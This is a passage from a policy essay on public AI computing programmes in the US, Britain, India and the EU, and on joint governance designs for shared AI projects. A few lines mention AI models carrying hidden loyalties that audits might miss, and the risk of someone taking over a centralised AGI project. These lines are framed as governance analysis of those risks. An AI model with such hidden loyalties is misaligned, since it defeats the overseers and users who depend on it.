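The main American programme for researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched with other agencies as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot included six national supercomputers, two of them at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC 2024). Davies and Vipra put its resources at $30 million from the government and $80 million from companies, so companies supplied almost three-quarters. NSF now counts over 25 private-sector partners, and *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research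 infrastructure* (Kelley 2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years. Divided equally, the original $110 million would give each of them about $122,000, about enough to rent seven H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. Later contributions may have raised the average.

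In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, to pay for a national portal, training, user support and coordination between suppliers of computing power. A separate $100 million, which NSF announced in August, will go to state and regional hubs. There will be ten hubs at first, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). If each hub received $10 million and spent it all on chips at $40,000 apiece, it could buy 250 chips.

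Britain's counterpart is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government had earlier paused a separate supercomputer project estimated to cost £900 million over five to six years. In January 2025 it promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Researchers who rely on public compute are therefore exposed to changes of government as well as to suppliers.

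India first planned a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs, then switched to subsidies. Davies and Vipra report a planned budget of 4,568 crore rupees (45.7 billion) over five years for this part of the IndiaAI Mission. Approved users choose their own chips and apply for help with the cost. By late 2025 the Indian government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme. The process for approving suppliers has favoured larger, established companies.

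California has a plan for a public cloud called CalCompute. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provided for a consortium to design it, preferably with the University of California as host, and set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for a report. The law made even this work conditional on funding from the legislature.

### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European programme is the largest of these. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU and participating countries fund together, is setting up 19 "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers computing time and technical help. The factories have 13 smaller "antennas". EuroHPC's JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque,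 is due in France in 2027.

The next step is up to seven "AI Gigafactories", whose legal basis is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which amended EuroHPC's founding regulation in January. According to *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), a summary by the European think tank Open Future, the regulation lets the EU invest in gigafactories and own a share of their computing time, which it passes on to European start-ups. It also sets a majority-ownership rule for the consortia and excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain. European officials have mostly used that phrase for Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The exclusion may be a sensible security measure, but it makes gigafactories even more dependent on American chips.

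Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large sites with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. According to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026), the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

Most of the headline €30 billion has not been secured. The EU and member states would provide €10 billion, and private investors the rest. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states are expected to match it, bringing the total to about €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. Most of the remaining public money depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that member states haven't agreed on.

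Public money will buy computing time at the AI gigafactories, not the machines themselves. Industry will lead the building and operation of the sites, with the EU and member states as an "anchor customer", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A text that the Council of the EU considered before adopting the regulation limited the EU's purchase to 17% of the capital cost. If member states bought as much again, the public share would be 34%, which fits the €10 billion out of €30 billion. The financing is therefore closer to a very large voucher than to public ownership, and the government's power over a gigafactory comes from a contract for about a third of its capacity.

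EuroHPC has already postponed its original deadline for bids, 12 November 2026. One group of bids is now due on 3 December and the other on 4 February 2027, the latter to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first would probably open in the second half of 2028.

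### How long a frontier training run would take

Training a model takes a certain number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. California's SB 53 treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶. An H100 chip can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but in practice it might reach 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For a machine with 25,000 H100s, the time for a run of 10²⁶ operations is

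10²⁶ / (25,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 117 days. The EU's tender suggests that its most powerful AI Factories have roughly this many chips, since it requires a gigafactory to have three to four times as many.

One user could have a whole public machine for four months only if everyone else were kept off it. A user with a 2% share has 500 chips and would need about 16 years for the same work. The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of hardware and treats every chip as an H100.

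| Hardware | Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| A typical Nvidia grant to a NAIRR team | 32 | 250 years |
| 2% of a 25,000-chip machine | 500 | 16 years |
| All of Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 18 months |
| 17% of a large gigafactory | 17,000 | 172 days |
| All of a 25,000-chip machine | 25,000 | 117 days |
| All of a large gigafactory | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 40 hours |

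The first row comes from TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026), which reports that Nvidia gives NAIRR researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. Each server normally holds eight GPUs. The last row is too favorable to OpenAI, which uses many of its chips to serve customers and could never put all of them into one run. The gigafactory rows are probably too pessimistic, because chips bought in 2027 or 2028 will be much faster than H100s.

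If each of the 600,000 planned chips were as powerful as three H100s, the seven gigafactories together would have about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, but more than two years later. Meanwhile, private companies are still building. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) notes that xAI's Colossus drew 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips, as many as a large gigafactory would have, and that Meta's planned Hyperion site could draw up to 5 gigawatts. At the same ratio of power to chips, Hyperion would hold over three million chips.

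Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would occupy the whole 25,000-chip machine for 19 months. By the time a public body finished a run of that size, private developers would probably have released several better models.

A 2% share is far too small for a frontier run, but it is enough to train a serious model in a national language. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the Korean model A.X K1 in roughly 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 500 chips, the same training would take 5 to 7.5 months.

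### Paying the chip designers

The details about A.X K1 come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The index covers 185 projects up to June 2026. CNAS counts a project as "sovereign" if a government backs it with material public investment and ties it to national strategic interests.

Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. The true share may well be higher, since some entries, such as a Spanish AI Factory for health, don't specify their chips. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects name at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all such projects, involve an American company. The share without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and the August update,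 which might reflect growing independence or just incomplete disclosure.

When a government buys chips from the leading supplier, it strengthens that supplier. The money helps pay for the next generation of chips, and users write software that works best on the current one. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, has become an industry standard. Davies and Vipra found that many governments also rely on hardware companies to train the people who will use the machines, a dependency those companies could exploit.

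France bought 112 chips from AMD for one of its national machines, which reduces its dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States, since AMD is also American. Switching suppliers in this way helps if the concern is one company's prices, but not if it is one government's export controls. Under the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, for example, Poland and Portugal would have faced national limits on chips from any American supplier.

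A chip supplier still has less power over a public machine than the provider of a hosted model has over its users. Nvidia doesn't see what researchers type into a model running on JUPITER, and chips already installed keep working if the US government bans further sales. This protection weakens as the hardware ages. Saari and Wu put the useful market life of AI hardware at two to six years, and Nvidia tries to launch a new product every 12 to 18 months. A government that lost access to new chips would have a few years to find another source before its machines fell badly behind.

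### Vouchers and free credits

Vouchers give public money to the incumbents more directly, because users tend to spend them at large cloud providers. If those providers own the data centres, the vouchers increase their revenue without adding any capacity that the public controls.

Vouchers may also buy less computing time from the large clouds. Saari and Wu cite Uptime Institute figures showing that a server with eight H100s cost an average of $98 an hour from a large cloud and $34 from a specialised AI provider. A $100,000 voucher would buy about 1,020 hours at the first price and 2,940 at the second. The large clouds offer other services that may justify part of the difference, but a scheme that admits only large, established suppliers can easily pay almost three times as much for the same chips.

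Customers also get used to a cloud's tools. When a government-funded voucher runs out, a start-up may find it cheaper to stay and pay the full price than to rebuild its software elsewhere. In the earlier formula for dependence, the voucher has raised the cost of switching. Large clouds give away credits because customers may likewise stay and pay when the credits run out.

NAIRR depends on donations of this kind. *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch, 2024) describes a public grant that pays for technical support to research groups using Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Nvidia donates the computing time, and researchers learn to work on its platform. The researchers benefit, and many couldn't have afforded the hardware. But if companies can stop giving when they like, a programme that got three-quarters of its initial resources from them has little power to object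 to their conduct.

Some interviewees told Davies and Vipra that in some voucher schemes, the government ends up subsidising deals between large domestic companies that want to train models and large foreign companies that supply the hardware. Neither side needs the subsidy, and the small organisations that the scheme was meant for get very little.

### Models trained in public and served by American clouds

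Saari and Wu, writing for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describe another way public investment helps incumbents, which they call "handover blindness". European policy has concentrated on training models and neglected inference, the running of a finished model for its users. A company might train a model on a public supercomputer, such as Leonardo in Italy or LUMI in Finland. The public machine doesn't offer a commercial service, so the company then rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to reach its customers.

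A European model's origin gives its users little protection once it runs on an American cloud. The cloud provider charges for every hour of use, and the US government can put pressure on the provider. Saari and Wu report that large American companies have 70% of the European cloud market and European companies have 15%.

They expect inference to matter more as models' abilities level off. Abilities show little sign of levelling off, but growing use is enough to make hosting important, because a model is trained once and may then serve millions of people for a year or more.

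It is less clear how often the handover happens. Saari and Wu describe their work as exploratory, based on public information about 19 cloud providers in a market where companies disclose little. A list of the models trained on European public machines, showing where each now runs, would test the claim much better. The problem is also milder for open-weight models such as A.X K1, whose licence lets any company host it commercially.

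European alternatives to the American clouds are in a weak position. About 78% of the 19 providers had a strategic partnership with Nvidia, and Nvidia had invested in some of them. Many of the largest specialised providers sell their spare capacity to the American companies they hope to compete with. For three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, customers other than Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia together brought in only about $1 billion of revenue. Providers also borrow heavily to buy chips that lose value quickly, so they can't wait long for hospitals or ministries to become customers.

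A gigafactory could face the same problem. If the public buys a third of its computing time, its owners have to sell the other two-thirds. The most likely buyers of that much are the American companies that already rent from other data centres. Such a sale would make the site profitable and might save public money, but OpenAI or Microsoft would then be using most of a European data centre that was intended to be sovereign. The European AI Forum may have had this in mind when it asked officials to protect European sovereignty in choosing the winners, in its letter *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). It wrote on behalf of over 3,000 European AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome because they also hope to be customers.

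### Who gets time on the machine

Public compute moves the power to choose users from companies to the government. Programmes select users by nationality, size, type of organisation, scientific merit or usefulness to a national priority. EuroHPC, for example, has reserved half of its computing time for researchers from across the EU and let member states control the rest. Saudi Arabia gives subsidised access only to start-ups registered there.

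Allocating public compute is hardest when someone wants to train a large model. The 25,000-chip machine could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year if it did nothing else, or it could give 28 chips each to 900 teams, about as many as NAIRR has reached. A programme that chooses the three runs gets models closer to the frontier, but it must also choose which three organisations in the country get one. Dividing the chips among 900 teams spreads access widely but leaves frontier training to private companies. A government can split the machine between the two uses, though every month given to a national champion leaves less time for everyone else.

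Even without favouritism, experienced applicants tend to win. Davies and Vipra found that academic researchers remain the main users of many programmes meant to reach a wider group, and they warn that the benefits can keep going to a small group that already knows how to use supercomputers. A hospital or charity may have a good project but nobody who can write the application. NAIRR's new centre is supposed to help by providing training and a single portal.

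Governments can also influence research through their budgets. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy committed $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). That is about 140 times the award for NAIRR's operations centre, whose deputy director describes the centre as specifically aligned with Genesis. Fusion and new materials are worthy subjects, and an elected government is entitled to set priorities, but a researcher who wants to study how officials use AI would have to ask the same government for computing time.

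In Europe, money also influences where gigafactories are located. EuroHPC JU tells applicants that each member state must finance its share of any gigafactory on its own territory, so a poorer country may struggle to host one. Its companies could still apply to use a site elsewhere.

Being refused public compute does less damage than being excluded from the American list of trusted partners, because the applicant can still rent commercial chips if it has the money. For a poor applicant there may be no difference. Davies and Vipra recommend published criteria, rules on conflicts of interest, and independent advisory bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies. They also suggest a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. These measures would make favouritism easier to see, but the government that pays for the machine could still change its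 budget.

### What a small share can do

The 16-year figure is irrelevant to most users, because they don't want to train a frontier model. Davies and Vipra's interviewees emphasised that researchers and start-ups mostly need small groups of GPUs, good software and somebody to help when something breaks.

A relatively small grant can give many people access to compute. The University of Cape Town is building a shared centre with about $4.2 million and hopes to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year, which works out to about $14,000 per user. These users will be able to adapt open models to African languages or local diseases without a foreign company's permission, though none of them will compete with OpenAI.

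Safety research benefits too, at least when it uses open models. A NAIRR team with four servers of eight H100s has 2.56 terabytes of memory, just short of the 2.8 terabytes that Kimi K3 needs. If the team compressed the weights to half their size, it could load the whole model and spend a month looking for hidden behaviour, without needing Moonshot's consent or risking the loss of an account for asking dangerous questions.

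Public machines are also a reasonable place to check companies' claims, since researchers there don't need an invitation from the developer. Researchers using NAIRR are only partly independent, because some of the companies whose models need checking also donate to it.

There is little evidence yet about results. NSF reports over 800 research projects and thousands of students, and TechNews mentions work on protein prediction, disease surveillance, physical simulation and energy materials. These reports show demand and activity, but not how much of the research would have happened anyway or whether any of it reduced the lead of the largest companies. A programme with more good applications than computing time could find out cheaply by choosing among the borderline applications at random and, a few years later, comparing the applicants who received time with those who didn't.

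### Conditions and purchasing

Governments could get more for their money by attaching conditions to it. The most common ones require users to publish their research or adopt a particular licence. Davies and Vipra suggest that users might also have to share the models they train, but could still sell products based on them. Profit-sharing and public equity stakes are rare, mainly because most programmes support basic research that produces no profits.

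An agency could also address the handover problem by requiring that any model trained mostly on its machines be available from at least two unrelated hosts, one of them outside the large American clouds. Start-ups might object, with some reason, that this restricts their business, because investors usually prefer a company that controls its own model. The agency would also have to make exceptions for models with dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens. For an ordinary language model, though, the requirement seems fair in exchange for several months of free computing time.

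Governments can also use purchasing to reduce their dependence on suppliers. Davies and Vipra propose setting aside part of a public facility to test hardware from smaller firms, which struggle to find a first large customer. They also recommend software that runs on several makes of chip. This approach let the Department of Energy move its scientific programs smoothly through several generations of hardware. Portable software would improve a government's bargaining position even if the government kept buying from Nvidia, because it could credibly threaten to switch. Competition law could add to the pressure on Nvidia, for instance by requiring fair access to CUDA.

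Saari and Wu want governments to buy chips slightly behind the newest generation because they cost much less. These chips are better suited to research and inference than to frontier training, and they use more electricity for the same work. The gigafactory tender instead calls for very large numbers of state-of-the-art processors, which leaves bidders little choice but to queue for the latest products of a few American companies. Saari and Wu also want investment in energy and power grids to come before investment in hardware, because power lines remain useful even if demand for AI falls.

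Perhaps the most useful change is to pay for running models as well as training them. If memory were the only constraint, the 500 chips that would take 16 years to train a frontier model could hold 14 copies of Kimi K3 today. A public service running such models could give schools, courts and small laboratories a good model that no American or Chinese company could withdraw or monitor. But the government running the service could monitor it, so users would need legal protection for their requests, and many would reasonably keep a second provider.

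The EU has moved some way towards this, since the gigafactories are supposed to offer inference as well as training. In May 2026, Saari and Wu wrote that the extent to which gigafactories and the smaller AI Factories could offer both was still debated. Serving the public also requires round-the-clock staff and reliable funding for as long as people depend on the service, which is harder to promise than a new supercomputer. If a public model shut down because of a budget dispute, a school that had built its lessons around it would be no better off than Fable's users were in June.

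## Shared infrastructure governed by several members

If several governments ran a public model together, and no single one could close it, a budget dispute in one country would be less of a threat to schools that relied on it. Sharing a machine doesn't by itself provide this protection, because one owner may still control it. Under joint governance, the members also decide who may join, what safety rules apply, when someone loses access and what to build next.

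CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, provides an example of a joint decision to withdraw access. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states announced that they intended to end cooperation with Russia, and they did so when the agreement expired in November 2024. Russian institutes had more than two years' notice, unlike Fable's users, who had none. Slow decisions protect users from a sudden cut-off but would be a serious drawback if a model turned out to be dangerous.

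### Who pays, who votes and who holds the weights

Proposals for joint AI projects mostly follow three designs:

| Design | Who pays | Who votes | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Member states, roughly by national income | Each state has one vote | The laboratory, unless members get copies or it publishes them |
| Consortium, like the satellite body Intelsat | Investors, by the size of their share | Member states, by share | The consortium, possibly in encrypted pieces spread among its founders |
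| Federation or cooperative | The members of each site | Each site's members on local matters, all sites on common rules | Each site, if the federation shares copies |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared laboratory, drawing on the examples of CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The laboratory would belong to mid-sized economies that have researchers and chips but can't stay at the frontier of AI alone. It would have a few main sites, because researchers and chips achieve more when concentrated. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and those that gave more might get wider rights to use the models.

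Its founders would still have to decide whether to license the models, serve them from a central body or publish them. That choice largely determines how much control members get, because a member that loses a vote can lose access to a centrally served model but not to weights it already holds.

Abecassis and colleagues think a group of states would find it harder than a single state to withhold a technology from everyone else, because the members' interests differ. That is plausible for an ordinary model, but less so for one that gives all the members an advantage over outsiders, since they would then share a reason to keep it to themselves.

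Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members invested money, earned a return, and had free access to the technical information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). An American company, COMSAT, managed the system for the first 15 years.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the AI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

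In a federation, smaller facilities each keep their own members and agree on some common rules. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose that a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest partners should jointly own and govern computing power, data and models. The coalition would start with pilot projects in areas such as green energy trade and biosecurity monitoring. The sites could train one model through federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. A member that left would keep its machines and data but might not have enough chips to train the next model alone.

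### How often a vote is decisive

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often a member is decisive, meaning that a winning group would lose without it. The formula is

power of a member = times that member is decisive / times all members are decisive

Suppose members A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The winning groups are A with B, A with C, and all three. A is decisive in all three groups, B only in the first and C only in the second. A therefore has three-fifths of the power, or 60%, and B and C have 20% each, even though B has 10 more votes than C. A also has a veto, because B and C together have only 50 votes.

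The table shows what happens when the shares or the threshold change.

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Winning groups | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 51 | AB, AC, ABC | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 40, 35, 25 | 51 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 52, 28, 20 | 51 | A, AB, AC, ABC | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 40, 35, 25 | 67 | AB, ABC | 50%, 50%, 0% |

With 40, 35 and 25 votes, any two members can win together, so all three are equally powerful. If A's share rises from 50 to 52, A can decide everything alone. A supermajority rule can leave a smaller member powerless, even though people often propose such rules to protect smaller members. In the last row, C has a quarter of the votes but no power under the higher threshold, because A and B can pass anything without C, and C can't help either of them win without the other.

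The index treats every group as equally likely to form, which is rarely true of governments. It also does not measure the influence members have before a vote. The United States had a majority in Intelsat's early governing committee, yet most decisions were unanimous, so the Americans presumably found it worthwhile to keep their partners content.

### An American majority

The United States started with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5% as new members joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. The other members initially held 39.9%, so the United States had to win over members with almost a third of those votes.

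For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so they and the United States could then overrule all the Europeans. The Europeans accepted these interim rules partly because the agreement promised a later renegotiation. From 1973 the American share was capped at 40%.

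Forethought's proposed AGI project would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, and so could any four other founders acting together. However, the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes for them.

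That omission could matter because the two-thirds rule might give a small founder either a veto over major decisions or no power at all, depending on which shares count. The other eight founders would together hold 15% of the shares. Another 10% would go to countries that stay outside the project but follow its rules, and 23% would be for sale to countries and companies. Only member countries could vote. If only the founders' shares carried votes at the start, the United States would have 52 of the 67 percentage points, or 78% of the votes, and under the draft treaty it could make every major decision alone. This would change only if other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale. If the rule instead required two-thirds of all shares, the nine founders' 67% would be just enough, and at first almost any one of them could block a major decision.

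The proposal's lists of major decisions don't include withdrawing a model already in use. Unless withdrawal counts as a decision about deployment, the United States could withdraw a model alone, as it in effect did with Fable.

Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, since Washington could instead leave AGI to American companies or start a national project. This is a fair point about bargaining, but a smaller country that joined would have to give up its own frontier training, which might have served as a fallback.

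Powerful members can also lose interest. By the 1990s, Intelsat had to compete with regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War had weakened its political purpose for the United States. Developed countries largely stopped supporting it, and it was privatised in 2001. Poorer members had benefited from rules that stopped Intelsat charging them more than it charged customers in competitive markets, but they couldn't keep the arrangement going without the richer members.

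### Ostrom's conditions for a commons

Users can form a federation without a treaty between states. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. She showed that a shared resource can survive without being sold off or put under state control, and identified eight conditions that long-lasting communities tended to meet.

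*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these conditions to classify shared AI projects. Its taxonomy pairs each of five things people can hold in common (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with each of Ostrom's eight conditions, restated as tasks that a community has to carry out. The 40 combinations make it easier to see that a project may share one thing well and another hardly at all. For example, a university network might divide its computing time fairly while one professor controls the finished model.

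Model weights differ from fish because copying them doesn't use them up. But Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, points out that somebody still has to store the files, check the data and keep the documentation current. Those jobs take limited time and money, and members may leave them to others. The conditions carry over to AI unevenly:

| Ostrom's condition | In a shared AI project | How well it carries over |
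|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Members know who belongs and what they share | Well, until somebody leaks the weights |
| Rules that suit local conditions and contributions | Computing time reflects need and what members put in | Well |
| Users can help change the rules | Members vote on access and safety | Well in a small group, harder with millions of users |
| Monitoring | Members check how others use the chips and models | Better for chips than for models |
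| Penalties that increase gradually | A member loses some computing time before facing expulsion | Well for hosted use, poorly once members have copies |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can go to an agreed arbitrator | Fairly well, though governments may ignore a ruling |
| Freedom to organise | Outside governments let the group run itself | Poorly where export controls apply |
| Several layers of governance | Local sites run themselves within a wider federation | Well |

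Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, reaches a similar view on several of these conditions. He thinks clear boundaries and layered governance suit a federation of public computing cooperatives, but conditions that depend on easy monitoring are harder to meet because models are opaque. A fisher can see a neighbour's extra net, but a member of an AI cooperative may have no easy way to tell whether another member has trained a hidden loyalty into the shared model.

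Lovén also warns that a cooperative shifts the gatekeeper's power to whoever writes the rules for allocating access. If the cooperative only rents a closed model, its managers decide which members can use it. Open weights alone would leave the advantage with the owners of the chips, so he would combine open weights with cooperatives, for instance by requiring a computing cooperative to provide open-weight models.

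### Apertus and the European Future AI Initiative

Switzerland has already built a public language model called Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data, so outsiders can check and reproduce far more of the work than with most open-weight models.

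Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 6% of California's 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. Apertus is useful for research and for languages that companies neglect, but it can't replace a frontier model for difficult work.

Apertus also lets many more people use the model than decide how it develops. A farmer in Kenya can run and change it without permission from the Swiss institutions behind it, but those institutions choose what to train next, and Swiss public money pays for it. Volunteers from many countries built the earlier model BLOOM, though they also relied on a French public supercomputer.

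On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. It will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

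The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these were H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use 70% of a year's allowance. In a year, EFAI could therefore train one model of that size, with little left for experiments, or repeat the Apertus run about 22 times. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, so EFAI is much more likely to gain influence through a new method than by matching the largest companies' spending. The Élysée announcement emphasises work beyond large language models.

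If EFAI's votes followed contributions, as Intelsat's did, who had the majority could depend on how computing time was valued. At $2 an hour, the countries' GPU hours would be worth about $1 billion over five years, roughly as much as the companies' €800 million. Counting only cash would give the companies most of the votes. One vote per country would avoid that problem but give Luxembourg as much say as Germany.

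### One project or several

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes putting nearly all frontier development into one project, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Governments could have the most advanced chips sold to the partnership first, and eventually only to it, instead of banning private training runs. The paper acknowledges that this would further concentrate frontier training, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

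The main argument for a single project is that competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety. A project without close rivals could stop for a few months to investigate a dangerous model. Governments could also spend more on protecting one set of weights than each company could on its own. If several countries owned the project, they would have a reason to insist on checks against the strongest member.

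Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that most of the supposed safety gains from centralising are doubtful. Regulation could limit the race between companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety because rivals look for faults in each other's systems. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own AI development. One set of weights might be easier to guard, but it would attract more determined attempts at theft. The paper concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good because of the power it would give the project.

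The harm would come partly from the loss of competition. A company with rivals has to sell good models or lose customers, whereas a single project could keep its best system for itself. There would also be fewer outside experts able to recognise that something was wrong. The project's managers could promise to sell access and accept inspections, but Forethought points out that they could break such a promise more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

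Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but they won't necessarily leave only one project. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to build, two developers could split the market and both make a profit.

By contrast, Forethought's later proposal for an AGI project tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, mainly because it could slow down at a dangerous point without letting one country control superintelligence. The two papers partly answer different questions, since an international project looks much better when the likely alternative is a purely American government project than when it is several well-regulated companies. While those companies are only a few months apart in capability, merging them would replace a check that already works to some extent with voting rules that nobody has tried on anything so powerful.

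If governments centralise anyway, Forethought's work on coups sets four conditions for making the project harder to take over:

- Centralise as little as possible, preferably through a public-private partnership, and let several organisations sell access to the models.
- Have several public bodies oversee the project, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries.
- Write formal rules requiring the AI to obey the law, forbidding its use for a person's or party's political gain, and guaranteeing that several groups share its best capabilities.
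- Divide authority inside the project so that no official can do too much alone.

One way to meet the first condition would be to limit the project to pretraining and safety tests. Private companies would then adapt and sell the nearly finished models. This would preserve some competition over price and service, but a hidden loyalty in the original model might spread to every product.

Oversight would be hard too, because the only AI good enough to audit the project's models might be another of the project's models, which could share any hidden loyalty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. Both seem worth having, but the project's leaders could replace the team. They would find it much harder to get rid of an independent developer with a comparable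 model.

### Sharing benefits without sharing decisions

An international project can pay countries that have no say in it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to spread the benefits of AI. A country can receive resources for development (such as computing power and data), access to finished systems, or part of the profits or tax revenue. They treat representation in decisions about AI governance as a separate step.

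Of the three, resources do the most for a country's independence, since people with chips and training can build something the donor didn't choose. Money is more flexible but doesn't help much if nobody will sell the country a good model. Hosted access may be the quickest to provide, but it may also be the easiest for the donor to withdraw.

The proposed AGI project would give countries outside it a share of the benefits but no vote. Countries would be "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models and avoided aggression against members. Those that qualified would share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion and 180 countries qualified, a country of 100 million people would receive about $280 million from the equal half and $610 million from the other, or about $9 per person.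 If the project automated most work, the country's citizens might lose far more than that in wages.

The country would also get cheap access to some models, but it wouldn't vote on their price or safeguards. The members would decide whether it was still in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose its payments, its access to the models and its right to trade in AI products. Dennis and colleagues list coercion as one of the main challenges of benefit sharing, and this arrangement would make coercion easy, because a government that relied on the payments would hesitate to oppose a member on an unrelated matter.

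Such an offer may still be better than nothing, and tying benefits to safety rules could discourage countries from racing to build dangerous systems. The threat of coercion would be weaker if an independent panel judged whether a country had broken the rules and payments continued during an appeal. Recipients could also elect a few representatives to the governing board. Their voting shares might be too small to give them any power by the Banzhaf index, but they would see the evidence and could object in public.

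### If the host seizes the site

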